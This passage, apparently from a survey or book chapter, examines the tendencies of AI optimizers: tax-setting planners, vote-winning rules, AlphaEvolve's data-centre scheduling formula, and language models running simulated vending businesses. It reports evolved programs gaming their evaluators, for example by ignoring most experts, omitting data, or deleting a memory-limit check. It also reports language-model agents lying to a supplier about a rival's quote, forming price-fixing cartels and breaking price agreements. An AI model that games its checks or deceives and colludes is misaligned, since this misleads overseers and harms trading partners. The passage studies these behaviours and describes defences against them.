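Training runs from different random starting points gave similar tax rates. On the researchers' measure of distance, the typical difference was 0.15 between two runs in the same setting and 0.57 between two runs in different settings. In some settings, water divided the map and only workers in one half could reach wood. The planner taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at a lower rate than income below 84 coins when the two most skilled workers were in that half, and at a higher rate when they were in the other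 half.

People chose the objective, the tax brackets, the equal sharing of revenue and the requirement that all workers face the same rates. The planner learned the pattern of rates in training, and nobody could easily have predicted it from the objective. This pattern is a stable tendency within one population, but it can reverse when a different group of workers has access to wood. A government could perhaps use the method, but would have no reason to adopt the rates from this simulation.

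### Moving income between years

The workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between years of high and low income. An invented example shows why this works. One tax system takes 20 percent of the first 40 coins, 60 percent of income between 40 and 160, and 20 percent of anything above that. Another takes 10 percent of income up to 160 coins and 30 percent of anything above that. A worker earns 320 coins over two years.

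| Income in the two years | Total tax, high middle rate | Total tax, rising rates |
|---|---|---|
| 160 and 160 | 160 | 32 |
| 40 and 280 | 112 | 56 |

With the high middle rate, alternating saves 48 coins because more of the income falls in the lower-taxed top bracket. With rising rates, alternating costs 24 coins. Accordingly, the simulated workers shifted income under the planner's rates and under the Saez formula, whose rates mostly fell as income rose, but not under the US rates.

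The planner lost more revenue as this gaming increased, but it still collected more than any other tax system. Because it trained with workers who were already shifting their income, its welfare score included the losses. It found rates that worked well despite the gaming, but they did not prevent it. The US rates did prevent it, but they produced less welfare in nearly every comparison.

Anyone who saw the planner's rates could have predicted the workers' response with the arithmetic above. An audit of the whole system would therefore be most useful for finding out which rates the planner chooses.

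### Soviet output targets

Soviet planners had similar trouble without any machine learning. They gave factories output targets, and managers' bonuses depended on meeting them. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because their targets were in tonnes. Changing the unit often led to a different problem. In a standard example, factories made sheet glass too thick when the target was in tonnes and too thin when it was in square metres.

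Factories also rushed to finish their quotas at the end of each month. Many managers avoided beating a target by much, because planners would then raise the next one. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

The timing problem can affect any planner that measures people's results by period, if those people control when the results appear. The ratchet effect could also occur in the tax game, since the planner receives last year's incomes before it sets new rates, and each of the four workers makes up a large part of the economy. But workers could gain from the income shifting that Zheng and colleagues describe even if the rates never changed.

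The game has no counterpart to the heavy chandeliers. A house earns its builder the same number of coins however well or badly it is built, and nobody can produce useless output that counts towards the total. Workers cannot conceal income as Soviet managers could conceal spare capacity, and the planner's data are always accurate. The planner's success against income shifting is therefore weak evidence that it could cope with false reports or shoddy goods.

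The simulated planner has one large advantage over the Soviet ones because it can try out millions of tax years before any rule takes effect. How much this helps a real government depends on whether the simulated workers respond as people would.

### People in the tax game

Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2020 with Americans who played for real money in groups of four. They chose one fixed set of rates that had done well in simulation and named it "Camelback" after its shape. They scaled the brackets down by a factor of three because people earned less than the simulated workers. They also removed trading, since no version of the trading screen was usable enough.

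On equality times productivity, the Camelback rates did about as well as the Saez and US rates and significantly better only than no taxes, so the planner's 16 percent lead over Saez in simulation did not hold with people. On weighted utility, the Camelback rates did better than all three alternatives. Removing trade may have reduced the planner's advantage, because trade created the interactions that the Saez formula ignores. People also behaved differently from the simulated workers in ways that affected productivity, with some blocking others from reaching wood and stone.

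*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) raises a further objection to the AI Economist, which one of the paper's co-authors, David Parkes, helped to create. It points out that the original planner set rates above 50 percent at every income level and up to 80 percent on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. The least skilled workers still ended up better off overall, because everyone received an equal share of the revenue. But voters might well reject such rates, and the planner's objective gives no weight to whether they would.

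Rawat, an economist, calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare formula and on the responses available to the workers. Rawat also objects that nobody tested whether the outcome depends on how training begins. The repeated runs from random starting points answer part of this objection, but they all introduced taxes in the same gradual way, which could favour some rates over others.

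Zheng and colleagues accept that their economy is too small and too unlike a real one to guide policy. They defend using rational workers as a benchmark, arguing that taxes involve high stakes and repeated decisions. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applies the method to a simulated epidemic and also does not endorse its policies for real use.

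### Training a planner to win votes

A planner from the AI company DeepMind had popularity as its only objective. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 10 or fewer. Players decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided the fund among them.

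Suppose the richer player receives 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others receive 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins. Three well-known rules would divide it as follows:

| Payment rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

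Equal shares encourage everyone to contribute less and rely on what others contribute. Paying players according to how many coins they contributed preserves the initial inequality. Under the third rule, the richer player in this example gets back less than they put in. In the experiments, richer players contributed little under this rule.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played, then trained the planner to win those networks' votes. They tested the resulting rule on new players, who tried it and one alternative before voting. The planner's rule won 66 percent of votes against equal shares, 61 percent against payment by coins and 55 percent against payment by fraction. It also won 62 percent against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won. In the most unequal groups, however, it did no better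 than payment by fraction.

Nobody knew what the winning rule was until the researchers studied it. They had deliberately built the planner without memory, so that its payments depended only on the current round. This let them vary the contributions of simulated players and plot the richer player's share. The plots showed that the planner paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This behavioural audit took fairly little effort because the researchers had planned for it.

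A careful reader could have predicted part of the rule. In the simulation, a player's vote depended on the payments they received divided by the coins they started with. An extra coin adds 0.5 to this ratio for someone who starts with 2 coins but only 0.1 for someone who starts with 10. Poorer players' votes therefore took fewer coins to win, and each unequal group had three such players. The near-total penalty for contributing less than half would have been much harder to predict.

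### The same objective with different voters

Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. It had the same objective, but in unequal groups it paid almost only the poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57 percent preferred the one developed with players that imitated people. The two rules did about equally well when all players started with the same amount.

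This is strong evidence that a planner's tendencies can come from the population it was trained on as well as from its objective. It is also a reason to be cautious about the AI Economist, whose workers maximised their own utility too.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained on majority votes could neglect minorities, and suggest adding protections to its objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. In their game, the poor were never outnumbered. An auditor could retrain the planner with three richer players and one poorer one, and change nothing else. If it then favoured the rich, its earlier policy of favouring the poor would have been a way to win the majority's votes.

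People could also game the training itself. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know a planner will learn from their behaviour may act differently to influence its final rule. For example, richer players could refuse to contribute in the early rounds of data collection so that the planner learns to pay them more. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the finished rules aren't guaranteed to prevent strategic behaviour either.

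### Larger economies and language models

Later simulations are bigger and closer to real data. Rawat describes TaxAI, which models up to 10,000 households using data from the United States. Its households also learned to avoid tax. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a basic income to TaxAI, and the government learns to set it together with taxes. Economies with and without the payments can then be compared.

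Simulating more households has not made the results more believable. Rawat reports a study in which a planner for 1,000 TaxAI households raised output per person to four times the level under the Saez formula and 19 times the level under the 2022 US tax rates. No change in income tax could plausibly make a real country 19 times as productive, so the figure probably reflects a flaw in the simulated economy or in how its households learned.

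Other researchers have replaced the trained planner with a language model. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that such a planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems in a simulation, ahead of the Saez formula, by increasing equality without reducing productivity much. *LLM Economist* (2025) also uses language models to design economic rules for simulated populations.

A language model is trained on a lot of writing about taxation, so the rates it proposes may reflect opinions in that writing as well as conditions in the simulated economy. To help separate the two, an auditor could run a paired test, changing only which workers have access to wood, as Zheng and colleagues did, and comparing the proposed rates before and after. If the best rates for the economy changed but the proposed rates did not, the model would probably be relying on what it learned about taxes in training.

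## Scheduling code written by AlphaEvolve

In the last of the tax simulations, language models proposed the rates themselves. Google's AlphaEvolve instead uses language models to write and rewrite a program, which then runs without them. One result is a short formula that helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve is an optimizer that can produce other optimizers, so a tendency in the finished code might come from the language model, the scoring or the search.

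### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the system. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that runs each candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database and puts the code into a prompt, along with other past attempts and their scores.
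2. A language model proposes a change, usually as a list of passages to replace.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, often with small tests first so that weak candidates drop out early.
4. The database stores the result. Programs with high scores are more likely to be the starting point for later changes, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't spend all its time refining one idea.

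The evaluator plays the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning, and it can be just as faulty a proxy. It must also be automated, since Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells customers that AlphaEvolve cannot search for solutions to a problem if a person must judge each one.

Any Google Cloud customer can now use AlphaEvolve, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that FM Logistic used it to improve its routing by 10.4 percent, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year.

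### A formula for Google's data centres

Google's scheduling software, Borg, assigns each job to a machine with enough free processors (CPUs) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its CPUs are idle, no new job can use those CPUs, which engineers call stranded.

AlphaEvolve found a formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If c is the share of a machine's free CPUs that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

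−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines whose CPUs and memory the job would use up at the same pace. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
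| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |

The machine with 20 free CPUs comes last for a good reason. Two such jobs would fill its memory and strand 16 CPUs.

The formula also has a less obvious tendency to pick the emptier of two equally well-balanced machines, because c + m is smaller there. In this example, the job goes to the machine with 8 free CPUs and leaves it with 6. If the next job needs 8 CPUs, it no longer fits on either of the balanced machines, although it would have if the small job had gone to the fuller one. Whether this matters depends on the mix of jobs and on Borg's other objectives, but anyone can find the tendency by putting a few numbers into the formula.

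Google tested candidates in a simulator that used snapshots of past workloads, then checked the best one on recent data not used in the search. The formula beat the existing one, so Google introduced it in all its data centres. On average, it recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

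Google preferred the formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues write that the formula performed better and was easier for engineers to understand, predict, correct and deploy. A network might rank emptier machines higher, as the formula does, but someone would have to run experiments to find out. The formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found capable of running the job, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

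### Google's advice on reward hacking

Most customers will have broader tasks and less readable results. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns them about three kinds of failure.

One is fixation on a single sub-score. If the objective is w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃, the search may find that S₂ is the easiest part to raise and neglect the rest. Google Cloud advises customers to lower that part's weight and adjust it over two or three trial runs. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* illustrates the problem with a program that plays matches and scores

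matches won + w × share of possible points.

Suppose one version wins three matches with 20 percent of the points, and another wins two with 90 percent. The version with more wins leads 3.1 to 2.45 when w is 0.5, but loses 3.4 to 3.8 when w is 2. Keeping w below 1 ensures that an extra win always outweighs any difference in points.

The search may also produce solutions that break a constraint if doing so raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it. Google Cloud recommends increasing the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that break the constraint are invalid regardless of score.

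Finally, a program may exploit the evaluator itself, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. Google Cloud recommends fixing the random seeds and testing the winner on data held back from the search. It also advises customers to:

- keep the scoring code where the language model cannot see it;
- reject programs that use commands for inspecting or controlling the system they run on;
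- check that nothing outside the marked parts has changed;
- run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs;
- distrust a program that finishes in microseconds, since it has probably stored the answers.

### How large a penalty has to be

A search that maximizes a score can pick an illegal plan if the penalty for breaking a rule is too small. Suppose a valid delivery plan scores 100, and another plan scores 130 before penalties but keeps two drivers on the road beyond their legal hours. If each violation subtracts 10 points, the search picks the illegal plan, which scores 130 − 2 × 10 = 110. The plans tie at 15 points per violation, so the valid plan scores higher only if the penalty is above 15.

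A plan that gains g points through v violations beats the valid plan if the penalty per violation is below g/v. A penalty that works today may therefore fail once the search finds a violation that gains more points. If a later plan scores 170 with two violations, the penalty has to exceed 35. Telling the language model that such plans are invalid might make it propose fewer of them, but if the evaluator still gives one of them 110, the search will rank it above the valid plan.

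Google Cloud's documentation gives conflicting advice on how to score invalid candidates. *Quantify the optimization target* calls a hard gate the "primary defense" against gaming. A hard gate gives every invalid candidate a failing score, however good it is otherwise. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a score showing that a plan is nearly valid guides the search better than a plain failure. It suggests penalties as large as 10,000 or 100,000 points.

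An evaluator can satisfy both aims. If valid plans always score at least 0, it can give an invalid plan −1 for each violation and no credit for anything else. The plan with two illegal shifts then scores −2, and one with a single illegal shift scores −1. The search can therefore favor the plan that is closer to being valid, but both score below every valid plan.

### Programs that cheated

A constraint can work only if someone has thought to include it. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve on ten computing problems. In one problem, a program had to balance the load from a language model's "experts" (specialised parts of the network) across several processors. It scored well by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. Another program was meant to find cheap ways of copying data between clouds, and it cut the cost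 by 90 percent by leaving out some of the data. A third program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running.

Such cheating was more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite the whole file instead of only marked passages. Cheng and colleagues stopped the trick with the experts by requiring at least one copy of each expert. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar omission in its evaluator, which did not check whether programs that chose what to keep in a limited memory kept the permitted number of items. The researchers added the check and reran the tests.

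In both cases, the researchers had to notice the odd behaviour first. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this step. A second language model checks each candidate program's code and excludes those suspected of cheating from being used as parents of later programs.

There is some evidence that this could work. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents ordinary programming problems on which it was easy to cheat. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and held-back tests added little. But held-back tests may be more useful for schedulers, which can fit their test data too closely without cheating in any obvious way.

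### Good scores on the tested workloads

Prism is a program that places language models on a cluster of GPUs, the processors that run them. A GPU is under pressure when the models on it receive many requests and little memory remains. The original 45-line program takes the most demanding models first and puts each on the GPU with the least pressure. Evolved versions scored about 20 percent higher on the benchmark.

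*AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined two evolved versions and found that both could do worse than the original on other workloads. One had grown to 456 lines and tried many arrangements, swapping models between GPUs as long as each swap brought an immediate improvement, so it could get stuck in an arrangement that no single swap would improve. The other, at 66 lines, gave priority to large models. When a cluster had many small but busy models, it could place them too late and overload a GPU.

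The shorter version also took much longer to run on large clusters. With M models and G GPUs, the original needs roughly M × G steps and the evolved version M × G². For 50 models and 100 GPUs, that is 5,000 steps compared with 500,000. A slow scheduler can leave a cluster with an outdated arrangement after demand changes. As with the spare minutes in Louisville's bus schedule, the benchmark did not reward preserving the original's speed on large clusters.

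Zhou and colleagues then automated the search for such weaknesses. Their tool works out which inputs are valid, then runs the original and evolved programs on the same inputs to find ones where the evolved program does worse. Separate language model agents look for crashes, slow running, heavy memory use and poor results. The tool found 49 distinct weaknesses in 30 evolved programs for five tasks: 25 involved speed, 11 memory, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 poorer solutions. Conventional random testing found some crashes but none of the poorer solutions.

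A single bad input counts as a weakness, even if the evolved program is better on most other inputs. The count of weaknesses therefore shows that good benchmark scores can hide failures, but not how often those failures would occur on a real cluster.

Warning the language model about all four kinds of weakness did not prevent them. Zhou and colleagues also tried running their tool on every candidate during the search, penalising any in which it found a weakness, and giving the language model the input that had exposed it. The tool found no weaknesses in the final programs, but Prism's improvement over the human version fell to zero, and the improvement in scheduling database transactions fell from 49 to 3.9 percent.

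Making the programs more robust did not always lower their performance. On the task of balancing experts, the program found with the checks scored 0.153, compared with 0.141 for the one found without them and 0.126 for the human version. The search selected programs for passing this particular tool's checks, so a different tool might still find weaknesses in them.

### Whose disposition?

When an evolved program tends to overload GPUs, the tendency could come from the language model that wrote the code, the search that selected it, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that programs written with GPT-5 averaged 461 lines and those written with Gemini 3 averaged 289. The search system affected length about as much, with averages from 262 to 458 lines across systems.

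Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that both the search system and the language model affect a program's weaknesses. With one search system, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced programs with similar weaknesses. With another, Claude's program for balancing experts had three kinds of weakness and GPT-5's had none, while GPT-5's transaction scheduler had nine separate weaknesses. But they tested only one finished program for each combination of task, search system and language model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

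A search can also make a rare tendency common. Suppose a language model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing a cheat on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If the cheat scores well, the search will build on it, and the final program may cheat every time. Knowing that the language model rarely cheats is therefore little reassurance about the programs the search produces.

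Someone who runs a data centre usually needs to test the finished program. Borg's formula will keep favouring emptier machines whatever happens to the Gemini models that wrote it. The language model and the search matter when Google wants another formula. To find out how much the language model contributes, an auditor could repeat the search several times with each of two models, keep the evaluator and the starting code the same, and compare the finished programs.

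### Language models that run a business directly

The language model's tendencies matter much more when it makes the daily decisions itself. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, sent urgent emails to executives and announced that the business was closing. When the daily fees continued, it complained about "unauthorized fees after business termination".

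A stocking formula in the same position would have kept placing orders or stopped. The emails resemble what a distressed shopkeeper might write. The model presumably learned that style from human writing or from its training in conversation, but we cannot tell which from this run.

Later models' behavior has varied widely in similar tests. Andon Labs, the company that runs Vending-Bench, reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, had largely abandoned such tactics. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other Andon Labs business simulations, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12.

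These models can also make explicit agreements, which Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms could not. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Such emails could be used in court as evidence of an agreement. An auditor could run the same competition with and without email to see how much of any price rise depends on the messages.

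*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with a written stocking rule. Each ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The models all had the same instructions and goal, which was to maximise cash plus the value of unexpired stock.

| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Variation between runs | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
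|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% | 89% | 0.60% |
| Written rule | 211 | 1% | 65% | 0.17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% | 61% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% | 82% | 1.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% | 32% | 0.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% | 42% | 0.60% |

(Variation is the standard deviation as a share of the average. The rule's figure compares different simulated markets, while each language model faced the same market three times.)

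Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing but left machines completely empty on a quarter of days. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept its machines stocked and threw away the most. The models had identical instructions, so nobody could have predicted these differences from the instructions alone. The differences may reflect skill more than preference, since leaving machines empty earns nothing. Three runs in one market are also too few to show how stable the differences are. Kimi K3's results varied so much that its three runs are little help in predicting a fourth.

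A vending company could instead have a language model write a stocking rule in advance, test it in a simulator and read it before use, as Google did with its scheduling formula. A rule that only sends order quantities cannot lie to a supplier or propose a cartel, but it might earn less than the best language model, since GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 47 percent more money than the written rule.

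## Whether optimizers can have values and character

Claude Fable 5 lied about a rival's quote to get a lower price from a supplier, and most people would readily call that dishonest. Borg's formula also has a tendency, but it would be odd to say that it likes empty machines. Describing a system with words such as "value", "goal" and "character" is a stronger claim than saying it has a disposition, and evidence for one of these descriptions may not support another. "Value" is the weakest of them, because in one sense a value is only the rate at which a system trades one thing for another, which an observer can work out from its choices.

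### The price of a late delivery

Suppose the courier firm's solver has three possible plans for the day:

| Plan | Cost | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 10 |
| B | $1,080 | 6 |
| C | $1,200 | 3 |

The solver picks B, which costs $1,080 with 6 late deliveries, over A ($1,000 with 10 late) and C ($1,200 with 3 late). Suppose its objective adds p dollars for each late delivery. Choosing B over A means 1,080 + 6p ≤ 1,000 + 10p, so p is at least 20. Choosing B over C means 1,080 + 6p ≤ 1,200 + 3p, so p is at most 40. Someone who has never seen the objective can therefore tell that the solver acts as if a late delivery costs $20 to $40. Choices on other days would narrow the range.

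*Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys the method behind this calculation. Ordinary optimization starts with an objective and finds the best decision, while inverse optimization starts with decisions and finds an objective that would make them the best. Sometimes no single price fits every decision, because the records contain errors or the decisions were inconsistent. The method then finds the price at which the decisions come closest to being the best.

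The result depends on what the observer assumes about the constraints. A solver with no price on lateness but a hard limit of six late deliveries would also pick B, the cheapest plan within the limit. Adding a fourth plan, with five late deliveries for $1,085, would distinguish these solvers. A solver that prices lateness at $20 or more would switch to the new plan, but one with only the limit would stay with B.

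Laufer and colleagues point out that writing a value as a constraint doesn't reward a solver for exceeding the minimum. If a city requires a developer to include some rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable plan will tend to include exactly that many. They also compare two ways to run a city's transport. Private companies could maximise profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements include money and access, but they can lead to very different services.

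### A district where the price is 12

Suppose the same analysis of the firm's choices in another district gives a value of about $12 per late delivery. Given the three plans above, the solver would choose A there, because A would come to $1,120, B to $1,152 and C to $1,236. Customers in that district would get ten late deliveries instead of six, and they could fairly complain that the firm's system puts a lower value on their time.

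Yet the firm may have written the same price, $24, for both districts. Suppose traffic in the second district is worse than the solver assumes, so two parcels arrive late for every one it predicts. The solver will spend up to $24 to prevent one predicted late delivery, which prevents two real ones, so it spends at most $12 on each. Nobody chose that lower price, and it isn't in the specification.

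Revealed and written prices can also differ because the search stopped before it found the best plan, or because a dispatcher changed the plan afterwards. Sometimes the observer is wrong about which plans were possible. If preventing a late delivery would have cost $13 but needed a van that was in the garage, the late delivery is not evidence of the price the solver puts on lateness.

Investors met a similar problem with Harry Markowitz's method for choosing a portfolio. Laufer and colleagues recount that it did worse than human decisions, and even worse than dividing the money equally, because it put too much into the assets whose returns were hardest to estimate. Suppose 20 shares will all return 5 percent, and analysts can estimate the returns of ten to within one percentage point but the other ten only to within five. Most of the highest estimates will be for the second group, so the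 optimizer will buy those shares. An observer might infer that it values uncertainty, although its objective contains no such preference.

An observer can infer from a system's choices the rate at which it trades one outcome for another. It is reasonable to call this rate a "value" as long as the observer states which options the system had, though the word does not imply that the system cares about anything. The rate summarises past choices and predicts new ones, and a wrong prediction can refute it.

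### What Dow's planners cared about

Human planners can say whether a weight inferred from their decisions matches what they had in mind. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a plant of the chemical company Dow that makes eight products, one at a time in a fixed order. Its planners decide how long to make each product. The paper lists seven things the planners might want to avoid, including storage costs, stock outside a target range, irregular production cycles and idle time.

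They inferred the weights from 50 past plans and tested them on 20 others. For any set of weights, a solver can find the plan with the lowest total penalty. The method looks for weights that minimise

Σ (penalty of the planners' plan − lowest possible penalty),

plus a small term that favours weights of zero.

The weight on storage costs came out at zero. An expert planner confirmed that the planners never calculate these costs, but said the costs still matter. The planners control stock through the target ranges instead. A cost can therefore have a weight of zero because another part of the objective already controls it.

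The expert also agreed that running short is worse than having too much stock, but rejected two other conclusions drawn from the weights. The first was that planners care more about stock at the end of a product's run than at the start. The expert said the start matters more, if anything, because planners can still change the end in a later plan. The second was that planners balance idle time against stock levels, whereas the expert said they hardly ever idle the plant on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and a high penalty on idle time would not have fitted those plans.

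One expert's account is limited evidence, since people can be wrong about their own motives. Still, the weights predicted stock levels much better than storage costs alone did, even though two of the explanations the researchers drew from them were probably wrong. An auditor inferring a solver's values cannot interview it, but can change a storage cost and run it again.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

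A system with a goal should find another way to reach it when circumstances change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of this kind from Kenton and colleagues, who count a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its decisions affect the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because, if it were rewired so that its signal for heat turned on the cooling, it would keep sending the signal as the room got colder. A courier firm's route-planning solver passes because it finds new routes when told that a bridge has closed. A trained policy that no longer learns may fail, although retraining it under the new conditions would probably change what it does. Whether it has a goal on this definition may therefore depend on whether its training counts as part of the system.

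John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, uses a looser standard. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he credits a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). He considers such language legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admits that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat and that he chose the example partly to provoke.

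He also gives an example from his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that the rooms were cold or the furnace's thermostat wrongly "believed" that the water was cold. It turned out that neither did, and that a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. This language helpfully separates a wrong reading from a failed action, but a plumber could make the same distinction without using mental terms.

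The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance, predicts its behaviour well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that some versions of this view would imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Dennett avoids this by requiring that the intentional stance explain a system better than the laws of physics or its makers' design does.

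Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also describe a popular theory that desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this theory, a goal is a kind of disposition, and even a simple reinforcement learning system could have one. Other philosophers also require conscious experience or the right internal representations. If they are right, nobody could establish that a route planner has goals just by observing the routes it chooses.

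### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which responds to inputs by fixed rules, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is how probable the observed behaviour would be for an agent, averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is how probable it would be for a device, averaged over the possible rules.

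The experiment used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to the square ahead and their own last move. The agents head for a balloon but sometimes make mistakes.

| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
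| Runs in circles | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Moves at random | Device | 12 to 1 |

A simple rule about turning predicts the triangle's moves far better than any of the four goals, even though someone watching it turn at walls might say that it wants to avoid them. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that picked moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

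By this standard, the courier firm's scoring rule is a device, since one line of arithmetic predicts everything it does. The solver is easier to describe by its goal, because no short rule predicts which of billions of routes it will pick. But that goal is the objective people wrote, so the firm learns nothing new by calling it a goal. The word "goal" is more informative for a trained policy, because people wrote the reward but not the policy itself.

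### Degrees of goal-directedness

A system can also pursue a goal more or less consistently. Lassiter and Bent list goal-directed behaviour as one of five ways a system can resemble an agent, along with autonomy, learning, coherence over time and interaction with its surroundings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula for goal-directedness, based on how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

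In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. For a choice between two options, the measure is

average of ln P(the mouse's choice) − ln ½,

where P is the prediction for a mouse that wants the cheese and has whatever level of skill fits best. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Subtracting ln ½, which is −0.69, gives 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its choices just as well.

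MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on small problems, but an auditor could use it to score the simulated traffic controller once for average speed and once for short commutes, to find out which goal better predicts what the controller does.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because the result depends on how the observer defines the goal. A mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or anything to eat, and all of these goals may predict the same moves. With two mice that respond to each other, the calculation quickly becomes impractical. That would be a problem for an audit of two pricing algorithms, because price wars depend on how each responds to the other.

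Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another network to identify each one's task from its internal numbers. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, the classifying network may be at fault. Arghal, Chen and colleagues had more success with a language model moving through a maze (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). They recovered a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the model's position and the exit.

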